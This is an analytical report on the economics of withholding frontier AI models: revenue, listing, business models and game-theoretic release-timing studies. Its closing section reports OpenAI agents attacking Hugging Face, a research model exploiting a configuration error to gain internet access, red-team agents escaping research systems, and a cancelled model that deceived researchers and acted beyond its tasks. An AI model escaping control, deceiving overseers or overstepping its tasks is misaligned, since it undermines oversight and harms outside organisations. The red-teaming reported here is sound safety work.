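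The saving shrinks when the shortage ends, because customers of older models will already have all the capacity they want, and a developer that delays a new model may be paying for idle chips. Anthropic agreed to rent capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's combined rocket and AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Leaving a tenth of that capacity idle for one month would waste about $310 million. A 63-day preview could therefore cost Anthropic more in 2027 than it did in 2026, even if the new model were no better relative to its rivals.

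### Anthropic's revenue during the restriction

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly while its strongest model was available only to partners. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion in early April, when it announced Mythos Preview, and reached $47 billion by late May, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that it had topped $65 billion by the end of July. That is consistent with the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in Anthropic's filings, which works out at about $68 billion a year.

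Anthropic grew while restricting its strongest model, but the restriction may still have reduced its revenue, because nobody knows how much it would have sold otherwise. At an average run rate of about $38 billion, the company would have taken in roughly $6.6 billion during the 63-day preview. If selling Mythos Preview to everyone had added 10% to that, Anthropic gave up about $660 million in revenue, more than the whole profit in the worked example. A loss of that size would be very hard to see in a run rate that rose by more than half in the same period.

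Several other things were also raising sales. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public during the preview, so ordinary customers kept getting better models. According to The Indian Express, existing customers were spending about nine times as much by September 2026 as they had a year earlier. The number of customers worth at least $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from about 950 to 11,900 over the same twelve months.

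Fable 5's withdrawal in June is no better a test. Anthropic had sold the model for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The government's directive did not affect Anthropic's other models, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public for 63 of 91 days, and by only 47% in the third, when the public could buy a Mythos-class model. These figures don't show that restricting models increases sales. thezvi suggests other reasons for the slowdown, including complaints about Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Fable's rules on keeping customer data, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and lower use in the summer. More than doubling revenue in three months also gets harder as a company gets bigger.

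Weekly revenue for each model would allow a better test. Analysts could compare revenue from the first weeks of a model that Anthropic held back with that of one it released immediately, and check whether customers who waited then bought more. They would still need to allow for the chip shortage, which limited sales of both.

### Investors and the share listing

Anthropic did not need income from Mythos Preview to pay for its next model. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and had about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. A developer with that much money can wait much longer to recover a model's cost than one that pays for training out of current sales, so the break-even delay in the example is less urgent. Investors will still eventually expect their money back.

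Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5, it announced that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the US financial regulator. The planned listing gave the company a reason to show investors that it could sell its strongest technology widely as well as to a few partners, though there is no public evidence that it affected the release date.

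Investors react strongly to signs of slower growth. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some were valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier, after it disclosed financial details at an investor event. That fall is more than a thousand times the $450 million cost of a month's delay in the example. If investors take a delay as a sign of slower growth, it could reduce the company's value by much more than the lost sales. A delay could also raise the company's value, since announcing a model that is too powerful to sell is a form of advertising. Stratechery mentions critics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing, although it finds the case for a cautious release plausible.

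Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its listing and raised $81.3 billion, about 40 times the cost of the model in the example. The shares opened higher, at $111.50, on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, or about $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic's savings would cover a few delayed models, but not years of slow growth on top of these commitments.

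As a listed company, Anthropic must also report its results every quarter. A 63-day preview lasts about two thirds of a quarter, so investors could see its effect within months, although they might not be able to tell it apart from the effects of other factors. But they have little power to force a faster release, because the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) adds that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Shareholders can still sell, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' shares.

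On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its models were safe, whatever the business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the prospectus warned investors that safety measures could cause the company to fall behind competitors without similar limits, and thezvi reads it as meaning that Anthropic will not slow down much unless the rest of the industry does too. In the example, a company would prefer a joint delay because a developer that waits a month alone loses $50 million, while one whose competitors all wait too makes $450 million before the cost of waiting.

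## Can restricted access be a business model?

A developer loses less by holding a model back if it can still earn money from it. It could charge a few customers a high price, sell security work to firms that the model's abilities put at risk, keep the model for its own products, or use the model's reputation to sell a weaker one. Anthropic and OpenAI tried some version of each in 2026, but neither has shown that a model can pay for itself while few people are allowed to use it. Anthropic probably came closest with Fable and Mythos, when it restricted only the dangerous functions and sold everything else.

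### Charging a few customers more

Some firms badly wanted Mythos Preview. JPMorganChase was the only bank on Anthropic's first list of partners, and within days the board of an Asian lender called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too, according to The Economist's *Release tension* (2026). Waters's Financial Times commentary, *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity*, adds that a software company may lose customers if a rival can say that Mythos has checked its products. Until 2026, developers had been cutting prices as they competed for the lead. If access stays limited, Waters expects adoption to slow because many less valuable uses would become too expensive, but says profit margins could rise.

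The buyers in this business model are large firms, and the developer gives up sales to everyone else. In the earlier example of a $2 billion model, general sales brought in $500 million a month after serving costs. Project Glasswing had about 200 members by June. To match that income, each member would have to contribute $2.5 million a month after serving costs, or $30 million a year, for a single model. Only about 250 customers spent $10 million or more on all of Anthropic's models together in the year to September, according to Financial Express.

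A few customers spend far more. Anthropic's five largest provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.65 billion each. But customers of that size are probably software or cloud companies that provide Claude to their own users, so they need a model they can offer widely.

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI, argues in *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do* that nobody is building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government allows. He was criticising government approval of customers, but the argument works equally well if the developer picks the 100 companies.

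Anthropic hardly tested a high price. It gave its first partners free credits and cut the price of Mythos-class access by more than two thirds in seven months. Competition would have made a high price hard to keep anyway. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes the leading models as basically commodities because they perform similarly. A restricted model avoids price competition only while it can do something the others can't.

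### Selling security work

When a developer announces a model that is good at breaking into software, it also creates demand for protection, since every firm running that software has a reason to pay for a check. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, quotes Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, as saying that Project Glasswing "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Nolan adds that such collaboration could strengthen Anthropic's standing with business customers.

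The developer can sell the results without giving customers the model, as Anthropic does with Claude Security. It could also sell labour. *AI value chain*, an analysis by Shisa.AI, describes OpenAI's Deployment Company, a subsidiary backed by $4 billion whose engineers work inside customers' businesses. Anthropic is reportedly forming a $1.5 billion joint venture with investors including Blackstone and Goldman Sachs. Neither is specifically a security business, but Glasswing found flaws faster than people could repair them, so firms may pay more for engineers who install fixes than for a better scanner. That work requires more staff for each new customer, so its margins are usually lower than those of software.

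Cheaper models limit what a developer can charge. Commey cites July 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which estimated the cost of a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens. At advertised prices, the attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both open-weight. A security team could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. These figures leave out labour and do not show that the cheapest model worked as well.

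So far, Anthropic has mostly been generous to security customers, offering free credits and ordinary token rates. Neither company's announcements include the revenue from these programmes. They may make money mainly by winning trust that leads to other sales.

### Keeping the best model for the developer's own products

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* explains when a developer might stop selling its best model. If one or two developers have a long lead, they should sell access at a large markup. If several have similar models, selling access earns little, and most of the profit goes to whoever builds the best products with the models or owns the computing to run them. A developer with a narrow lead will soon have to compete on products anyway, so it may do better to keep its strongest model to itself and build things that rivals with older models can't.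 The article places OpenAI and Anthropic in this position.

Stratechery reaches a similar conclusion based on how quickly others copy models. If rivals distil each new model and free alternatives become good enough, a developer may never recover its costs from selling access. The developer therefore needs something harder to copy, such as a direct relationship with users. A company whose staff do most of their work inside Claude can't replace it as easily as a programmer can change the model behind an application. In June, Stratechery predicted that Anthropic would offer its models' abilities through products for particular kinds of work while restricting the API, and would justify this on safety grounds.

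Claude Security fits the prediction, but Anthropic also sells Fable 5.2 through its API, at a lower price than Fable 5. So far, the company has kept only some functions inside its own products.

Developers can favour their own products without withholding anything. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly subscription bought up to $8,000 of Claude use at API prices, or $14,000 of use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. An outside software firm that pays API prices would struggle to match that. Anthropic and OpenAI have since trimmed these subsidies, although SemiAnalysis still found Anthropic's plans worth more than five times as much as OpenAI's in October (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap*). The real subsidy is smaller than these figures suggest, because few subscribers use their whole allowance.

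Big Technology's main objection to its own argument is that withholding the best model would probably demolish the income from outside developers. Anthropic expects consumption-based revenue, which customers pay according to use, to remain the substantial majority of its total. Some of that comes from its own tools, because its business plans also charge by use. If outside developers provided 40% (an invented figure), that would have been about $6.8 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic would keep some of it, since those customers could still buy older models, but its own products would have to replace the rest.

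Sam Altman also rejected the idea, saying of the best models, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers about five weeks after it first warned about the model, which is better evidence of the company's position than Altman's promise.

A developer can also use its best model for research. Nobody pays directly for this use, and the developer's return is a better next model. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it secretly weakened the model's answers to requests about building large language models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it began sending such requests to Opus 4.8 and telling the user.

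Anthropic said it adopted the policy to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, disputed this reason and asked readers to imagine Microsoft barring customers from using its tools to build competing software. Anthropic loses almost no sales under the policy and may protect its lead, so a company that cared only about profit might have chosen it too.

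### OpenAI and Cursor

Developers that keep their best models for themselves also risk losing the software firms that buy from them. Cursor, an AI coding tool, lets companies switch models without teaching their staff a new program. It buys models from Anthropic and OpenAI and competes with their own tools, Claude Code and Codex. The Economist argued that restricted models would shift power back to the developers because Cursor couldn't build on them.

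On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. SpaceX, which makes the competing Grok models, had bought Cursor. OpenAI cited its past experience of Elon Musk's companies violating contracts. Cursor replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day.

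The decision concerned one customer that a rival had just bought, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI wants to reserve its models for its own products. OpenAI may also have worried that SpaceX would use Cursor's access for distillation. Anthropic's response shows why cutting off a software firm does little to hurt it when another developer sells a similar model. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their best models in-house, Cursor would have fewer options, but either company could then win the other's former customers by selling again.

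A quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from five customers, so it has more reason than most to keep outside firms happy. It warns in its prospectus that large customers could cut their spending or stop buying. A customer that fears losing access can protect itself by splitting its purchases between suppliers. In an essay quoted by Stratechery, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that a company should be able to replace a general model without losing the expertise it has built around it. Microsoft would benefit if customers agreed, but the advice is sensible for any firm that has seen a supplier withdraw a model.

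### Using a restricted model to sell another

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, its chart of test results included Mythos Preview, which beat Opus 4.7 on all 11 tests that compared them. Romero (2026), in *Why You Can’t Trust Anthropic Anymore*, wondered why the company would publicise a model it would not sell. One possible reason is that businesses choosing a supplier for several years care which developer is ahead, even if they can't yet buy its best model.

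Under this approach, ordinary customers pay, and the developer gives up very little because it would have sold them the same model anyway. But it risks annoying them, because Anthropic's chart showed Opus customers that they were getting the second-best model, and some may have put off spending until the better one came out. The advertising effect became more useful to Anthropic in June, when it launched Fable 5 on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, because every serious flaw that a Mythos partner finds now also advertises Fable.

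It is hard to tell how many sales came from the publicity. Nolan put Anthropic's value at about $380 billion in April, and Sureka reports in *Anthropic expands Mythos-class model access with Claude Fable 5* that it reached $965 billion in a funding round completed before Fable's launch. But revenue was also growing very quickly, and the April figure probably came from an earlier funding round, when the company was much smaller.

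### Are the warnings marketing?

Even before Mythos, critics accused Anthropic of profiting from fear. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* describes the view that the company's warnings are self-serving because they make it seem more powerful and valuable. The history of GPT-2 supports the critics. OpenAI withheld that model in 2019, when Dario Amodei was its research director, and nothing disastrous followed its release. The Economist's *Mythical monster* (2026) makes this comparison but suggests that Amodei may be right this time.

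Waters points out that the mystique around Mythos was useful to Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares, since investors worried that AI models were becoming interchangeable. He also quotes Bruce Schneier, who thought Anthropic could just as easily have given its warning six months earlier or later, and that it lacked the capacity to meet demand for Mythos. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but thought it probably didn't have enough chips to serve the model widely. Ball expected developers to hold back their best models for reasons including computing limits, competitive advantage and safety, according to *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, iPress.ua's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

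Anthropic gave security as its reason for restricting access. Amodei has also answered the complaint that AI leaders' warnings have turned the public against the technology. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), he blames a much older distrust of companies and governments and dismisses the idea of a glossy campaign about AI's benefits. His account of his own motives can't settle the question, so the company's behaviour matters more.

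A chip shortage could explain why Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it doesn't explain the blocks on Fable 5. The blocks saved little computing, because fewer than 5% of sessions switched to the cheaper Opus 4.8. If the company only wanted to ration chips, it could have raised the price or limited everyone's use. The blocks also annoyed legitimate security researchers, who would have been paying customers.

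The prospectus also counts somewhat against the marketing theory. thezvi notes that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the danger from AI. A company that used fear mainly to impress investors would presumably have emphasized the danger there, although lawyers write prospectuses cautiously.

Independent tests support part of each side's case. Commey reports that, in the UK institute's July cyber evaluations, leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. The institute considers its evidence from longer simulated attacks weaker because it used only a few of them. If strong cyber abilities become freely available within months, Anthropic had good reason to warn defenders. The tests also support Schneier's point that progress was fairly steady and April 2026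 was not a unique moment.

The results from real software are mixed too. Mozilla fixed many more flaws with Mythos Preview than with an older model, but outside maintainers rated far fewer of Anthropic's findings as serious than Claude did. In June, when the government objected to a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, Anthropic said the method had found only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. By then, Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, which gave it a reason to play down the danger.

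Better evidence could come from Anthropic's next restricted model. The company expected to have all of the computing capacity it was renting from SpaceXAI by December 2026. If it holds back another model while it has chips to spare, a shortage can't be the main reason. An outside body could also test a new model before the developer announces it, and compare it with models already on sale, giving each the same number of tokens. The size of the gap would help show whether the developer's warning was exaggerated. Internal records from the time of the decision, such as demand forecasts and the safety team's advice, would be the most direct evidence of motive. They might well show that both accounts are partly true.

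### Who bears the cost of restriction?

Even a developer that sincerely worries about misuse may restrict a model too much. Commey writes a private laboratory's goal as U = π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm to society over time, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory weighs against its profit. J includes harm from attacks that excluded defenders could have prevented with the model.

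Suppose restricting a model earns the developer $300 million more than releasing it widely, but leads to $500 million of extra damage to organisations without access. Society is $200 million worse off, even if the developer's whole profit counts as a benefit. If the developer bears 10% of the damage, it sees a cost of only $50 million and restricts the model. It would choose a wide release only if it bore more than 60%. (These figures are invented.)

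Commey also describes the opposite problem. A company may give a model away because this weakens a competitor's product, encourages others to build on its technology or makes the model a standard, while misuse harms people outside the company. If an open release is worth $100 million to a company and causes $400 million of harm, a company that bears 10% of the harm, or $40 million, will still publish the weights.

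Meta may have a commercial motive to publish model weights, because cheaper models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Meta, which doesn't depend on selling access to models. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Meta launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October and published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, three days later. Patience says that Meta makes no money directly from either and argues that open-weight models can hold down prices without winning much of the market. Whether Meta's release was excessive depends on how much misuse it causes, which nobody has measured.

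Liability law could bring both kinds of company closer to society's interests by making them pay for more of the harm. The balancing duty described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also covers people materially affected by the company's conduct. That duty should raise Commey's χ, but excluded defenders have no seat on the board, and the duty does not set a value for their losses.

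Developers also try to influence the rules for their competitors. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and both stand to gain if governments examine those models more closely, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes. Their warnings may still be correct. Commey recommends assessing the security benefits of a restriction separately from the developer's profits, the benefits of wider access and the harm to outsiders.

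Schneier on Security argues that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail in the financial markets, the United States should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would remove private profit from decisions about who gets access, but the officials making those decisions could have political interests of their own.

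## Does restricted access slow the race between developers?

Restricted access can slow the race to sell new models only if every leading developer accepts the same delay. It does little to slow the race to build them, because a developer can use a model internally while its customers wait. OpenAI slowed its development in 2026 by pausing training, which is a separate decision from limiting who can buy a model.

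### Why two developers may both release too early

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study release timing as a game between two identical firms over two periods. Each firm has a new AI product that may be unsafe. It can release the product immediately, or test it in the first period and release it in the second if the test finds no problem. A safe product earns money in every period it is on sale. An unsafe one causes a disaster on release, and the firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws it.

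If both firms are selling, they split the market equally, but a firm that released a safe product in the first period keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. This first-mover advantage could arise because users' data improves the product, customers find it hard to switch, or a firm with better models can use them to build the next ones. Developers also build their models in similar ways, so if one firm's product is unsafe, the other's is more likely to be unsafe too.

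The firms' choices depend mainly on two quantities. One is the profit a firm expects in the first period if it is alone in releasing immediately:

Eₛ = (1 − p) − pL

Here p is the chance that the product is unsafe, and L is the firm's share of the damage. Both profit and damage are multiples of what a safe product earns in one period without competition. The other quantity is the gain from getting ahead of the rival:

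Eₚ = δ × B × (k − ½)

The first mover's market share is k, the weight on second-period profit is δ, and B is the chance that both products are safe. B equals (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ ranges from 0 for unrelated risks to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose tests catch every unsafe product and Eₛ is negative, so an immediate release loses money on average. The firms would then earn the most in total if both waited. But if Eₚ is larger than the expected loss, each firm does better by releasing immediately, whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If Eₚ is between half the loss and the whole loss, a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the fear of missing out. If Eₚ is less than half the loss, both wait. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that release together split the first-period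 market, and therefore the loss.

Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion per period without competition, and a disaster would cost the firm $4.5 billion. Each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5, and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose $100 million, because its expected earnings are $800 million (80% of $1 billion) and its expected disaster costs are $900 million (20% of $4.5 billion). The chance that both products are safe is 72%. The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

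| First mover's share | Both wait | Both release early | Releases early alone | Waits while the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 440 | 390 | 484 | 296 | Both release early |
| 60% | 440 | 390 | 412 | 368 | Both release early, or both wait |
| 55% | 440 | 390 | 376 | 404 | Both wait |

With a 70% share, a firm earns more by releasing early whether its rival waits ($484 million against $440 million) or also releases early ($390 million against $296 million). Both therefore release early, and each earns $50 million less than if both had waited.

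Correlated risks make the race more likely because the products are more often safe together, and a head start is worth most when there is a competitor. If the first mover keeps 65% of the market, the expected gain (Eₚ) is $96 million with unrelated risks and $120 million with identical ones. The expected loss is $100 million in both cases, so releasing early is better regardless of what the rival does, but only when the risks are identical.

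Making firms pay for more of the damage may not stop the race. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would make a single firm's choice match society's interests. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, the firm should pay half of the damage, which is $4.5 billion of a $9 billion disaster in their example. Under that rule, two competing firms still release early if the first mover's share is 70%, and society is $200 million worse off than if both had waited.

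These results depend on strong assumptions. Real developers are not identical, and no test catches every dangerous flaw. The game also assumes that a disaster happens immediately and that withdrawing the product ends the harm. The firms would learn nothing in the first period about a flaw that took years to appear, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

### When each developer waits for the other

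Instead of racing, two firms may each hope that the other releases first. This can happen if their products have the same flaws and testing is unreliable, because each firm can then learn whether its own product is safe by watching its rival's release.

Suppose the risks are identical, tests catch 70% of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. A disaster now costs a firm $6 billion, and the other numbers stay the same. If both firms wait, each expects about $94 million. A firm that releases alone expects only $40 million, while its rival expects $360 million by watching. So neither releases, although together they would expect $400 million if at least one released, compared with only $188 million if both wait.

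Choi and colleagues also study imperfect tests and partly correlated risks, but only for firms whose share of the damage equals one period's profit. As the products become riskier, the firms' likely mistake shifts from racing to waiting too much. When the chance of an unsafe product is above about 73%, both wait, which is also best for their joint profits. The analysis doesn't cover a small chance of a very large disaster, which is probably closer to what worries the developers of frontier models.

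### What a preview changes

A firm in this game releases its product either to everyone or to nobody, so the effects of a preview have to be inferred. The inference depends on whether the firms are racing or waiting.

A preview can help when each developer is waiting for the other to go first. In the second example, suppose a developer offers its model to a tenth of the market, and this is enough to show whether the model is safe. Its expected first-period loss falls from $400 million to $40 million. If the model is safe, both developers sell their models in the second period. The developer that ran the preview expects to earn $360 million even if it gains no lasting advantage, compared with $94 million if both wait, so it is worthwhile for one developer to run the preview alone.

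For competing developers, a preview may just be a cheaper way to race. In the first example, a developer that previews its model to a tenth of the market expects to lose $10 million in the first period instead of $100 million. If the preview wins enough important customers to secure a 60% share later and the rival waits, the developer expects to earn $502 million, compared with $440 million from waiting and $484 million from releasing to everyone. If the preview wins no lasting customers, the developer earns $430 million and would do better to wait. Project Glasswing's first named partners were mostly large companies, so a preview could plausibly win important customers.

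Both calculations assume that harm is proportional to the number of customers, which would be wrong if someone stole the model from a partner. They also assume that giving a small group access reveals the danger. Vetted partners can find bugs and unreliable behaviour, but they are unlikely to show how criminals would use the model, and criminal use was Anthropic's main concern about Mythos Preview.

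A delay removes the first-mover advantage only if it applies to every rival. If one developer in the first example has to wait and the other doesn't, the one that waits earns $94 million less than in a race, and its rival earns $94 million more. If both have to wait, each earns $50 million more than in a race. Anthropic's preview of Mythos did not restrict other developers, and OpenAI began selling a model of similar overall ability while the preview was still running. The US framework is voluntary, so it cannot guarantee a joint delay either.

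### Regulating tests and releases separately

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a two-stage rule gives the best result for society in their economic model. The regulator first either allows an immediate release or requires a test with a limited number of users. If it requires a test, it then uses the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the product.

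Testing with few users makes sense because harm to the public grows with the number of users, while even a small test may reveal risks. The chance of learning about the risks is modeled as (n/K)^α, where n is the number of testers, K is the number that would make learning certain, and α is less than 1. If K is one million and α is 0.5, a test with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of revealing the risks, and one with 250,000 has a 50% chance. The first testers are the most useful because each additional tester raises the chance by less.

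A tax on harm does not work as well, because developers and regulators may disagree about the risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product will cause $10 billion of damage, and will tax the developer for the full amount if it does. The regulator expects the tax to cost the developer $1 billion on average. A developer that puts the chance at 1% expects to pay only $100 million, so it may release a product that the regulator would want to test. The regulator could correct for this by raising the tax tenfold, but only if it knew the developer's estimate of the risk, which it doesn't need to know under the two-stage rule.

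This result also rests on strong assumptions. The analysis includes only one developer, so there is no race for the two-stage rule to stop, and the developer and society permanently disagree. The regulator must have the skill to judge the test and the power to enforce its decision.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of a developer voluntarily running a limited test. The example only partly fits, because Anthropic mainly wanted to give defenders a head start.

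### Why a tax on harm may not stop the rush

Another economic model adds competition to the problem of taxing harm. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint that has not been peer reviewed, each of two firms chooses when to release its product, which becomes better and safer the longer the firm works on it. The first firm to release gets a larger market share, so each has a reason to release slightly before the other.

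In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70% of the market. Without regulation, a firm releases its product after 0.38 units of time, at about 32% of its maximum quality. The best release time for society would be 2.64, at about 93%. A tax equal to the harm moves the release to 0.78, at about 54%. This closes only 18% of the gap in time but recovers 54% of the lost benefit to society, because the earliest improvements prevent the most harm. A gap remains because the tax makes a firm pay for the harm but doesn't remove the reward for being first. Qi finds that adding a minimum quality standard closes the rest of the gap.

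Qi's claim that both firms release at the same time, at 0.38, doesn't fit the preprint's own numbers. A firm that released then would split the market and earn about 0.15, while a firm that waited until 2.40 and took the remaining 30% would earn about 0.21. It seems more likely that one firm would rush and the other would follow much later. The finding about the tax still applies to the firm that rushes, but the estimate of the benefit to society would change.

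Qi also finds that mandatory waiting periods can backfire. If a firm must stop improving its product once the product is announced, a waiting period gives the firm a reason to announce earlier. With a wait of 0.19, the firm would announce at 0.19 and release at 0.38 as before, but the product would be at only 17% of its maximum quality. If the firm can keep working during the wait, the problem disappears and the product gets better. Anthropic used the Mythos preview to develop safeguards for Fable 5, so its work did not stop during the preview. A government review of a finished model might stop a developer's work if the developer could not change the model without restarting the review.

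The assumption that better products are always safer fits the restricted models of 2026 poorly. More development would have made Mythos Preview better at finding software flaws, but safer only if Anthropic had spent the time on safeguards. A minimum standard would therefore have to measure safeguards instead of general ability.

Qi extends the model to staged releases and finds that limited stages get shorter as the first-mover advantage grows, because developers lose more with each day they wait. The previews of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were much shorter than the earlier Mythos preview, which fits this prediction, but the three developers had different reasons for their previews.

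The two economic models also differ on how open-weight models affect the race. Choi and colleagues suggest that governments could support open-weight models to reduce the first-mover advantage, and so reduce racing. In Qi's model, a leading firm releases earlier if it expects a slower rival to give its model away, because it wants to earn what it can before prices fall. The two effects could occur together, and neither paper measures their size.

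### Using a withheld model to build the next one

In all of these economic models, a firm gets ahead at release. But better internal models, one source of the first-mover advantage, do not require a release. Choi and colleagues describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a lab with stronger models makes faster progress on its next one. A developer can keep this benefit while restricting customers' access to the model.

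Suppose a developer's next model needs 12 months of work with its old tools, or 10 months with the help of its newest model. If the developer withholds the newest model from customers for two months but lets its staff use it, the next model still takes 10 months. If it also bars staff from using the newest model for those two months, the next one takes about 10 months and 10 days. If it stops all work for two months, the next model takes 12 months. With these invented numbers, restricting access, even internally, delays development much less than stopping work for the same period.

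In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company's research shows AI agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Lehane also says that AI systems are not yet independently building their successors.

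These figures probably overstate the increase in speed. A company can produce much more code without finishing a model much sooner if its researchers spend most of their time deciding which experiments to run or waiting for results. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much work Claude led. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes an independent test in which agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected both results.

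Even a modest increase in speed would make restricted access less effective at slowing the race. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether this gain, and any computing capacity that a preview frees for research, outweighs the income and information that ordinary users would have provided. A direct comparison would need records of how much computing and staff time each developer spent on its next model before, during and after a preview.

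### When developers did slow down

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. The first pause lasted two weeks and followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The second came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake.

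The September pause went further than a restricted preview because it covered internal use as well as training. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own setup, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems it found and cut off internet access for training its frontier models. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV.

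An 11-day pause is short compared with the time it takes to build a frontier model, but it matters in a close race. The median top model leads Epoch AI's index for seven weeks, and 11 days is a little over a fifth of that. The pause probably delayed work by less than 11 days, since researchers could still plan experiments and work on other models, though the restrictions on internet access may have slowed them further afterwards.

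OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had expected the model to be much better at tasks done without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they had given it. Its independence would have made it more useful to customers but also made these failures more dangerous.

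The cancellation slowed OpenAI's sales of its best technology more than its development, and the company clearly remained in the race. It continued to sell GPT-6 Astra, and it had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before. Less than two months after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it said beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's share listing, though there is no public evidence that the listing affected the date.

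These cases suggest that developers will slow down after a serious incident or a bad test result. They are weaker evidence that developers would slow down just because a model was very capable. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since an agent that breaks into other organisations' systems could lead to lawsuits and drive away customers. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

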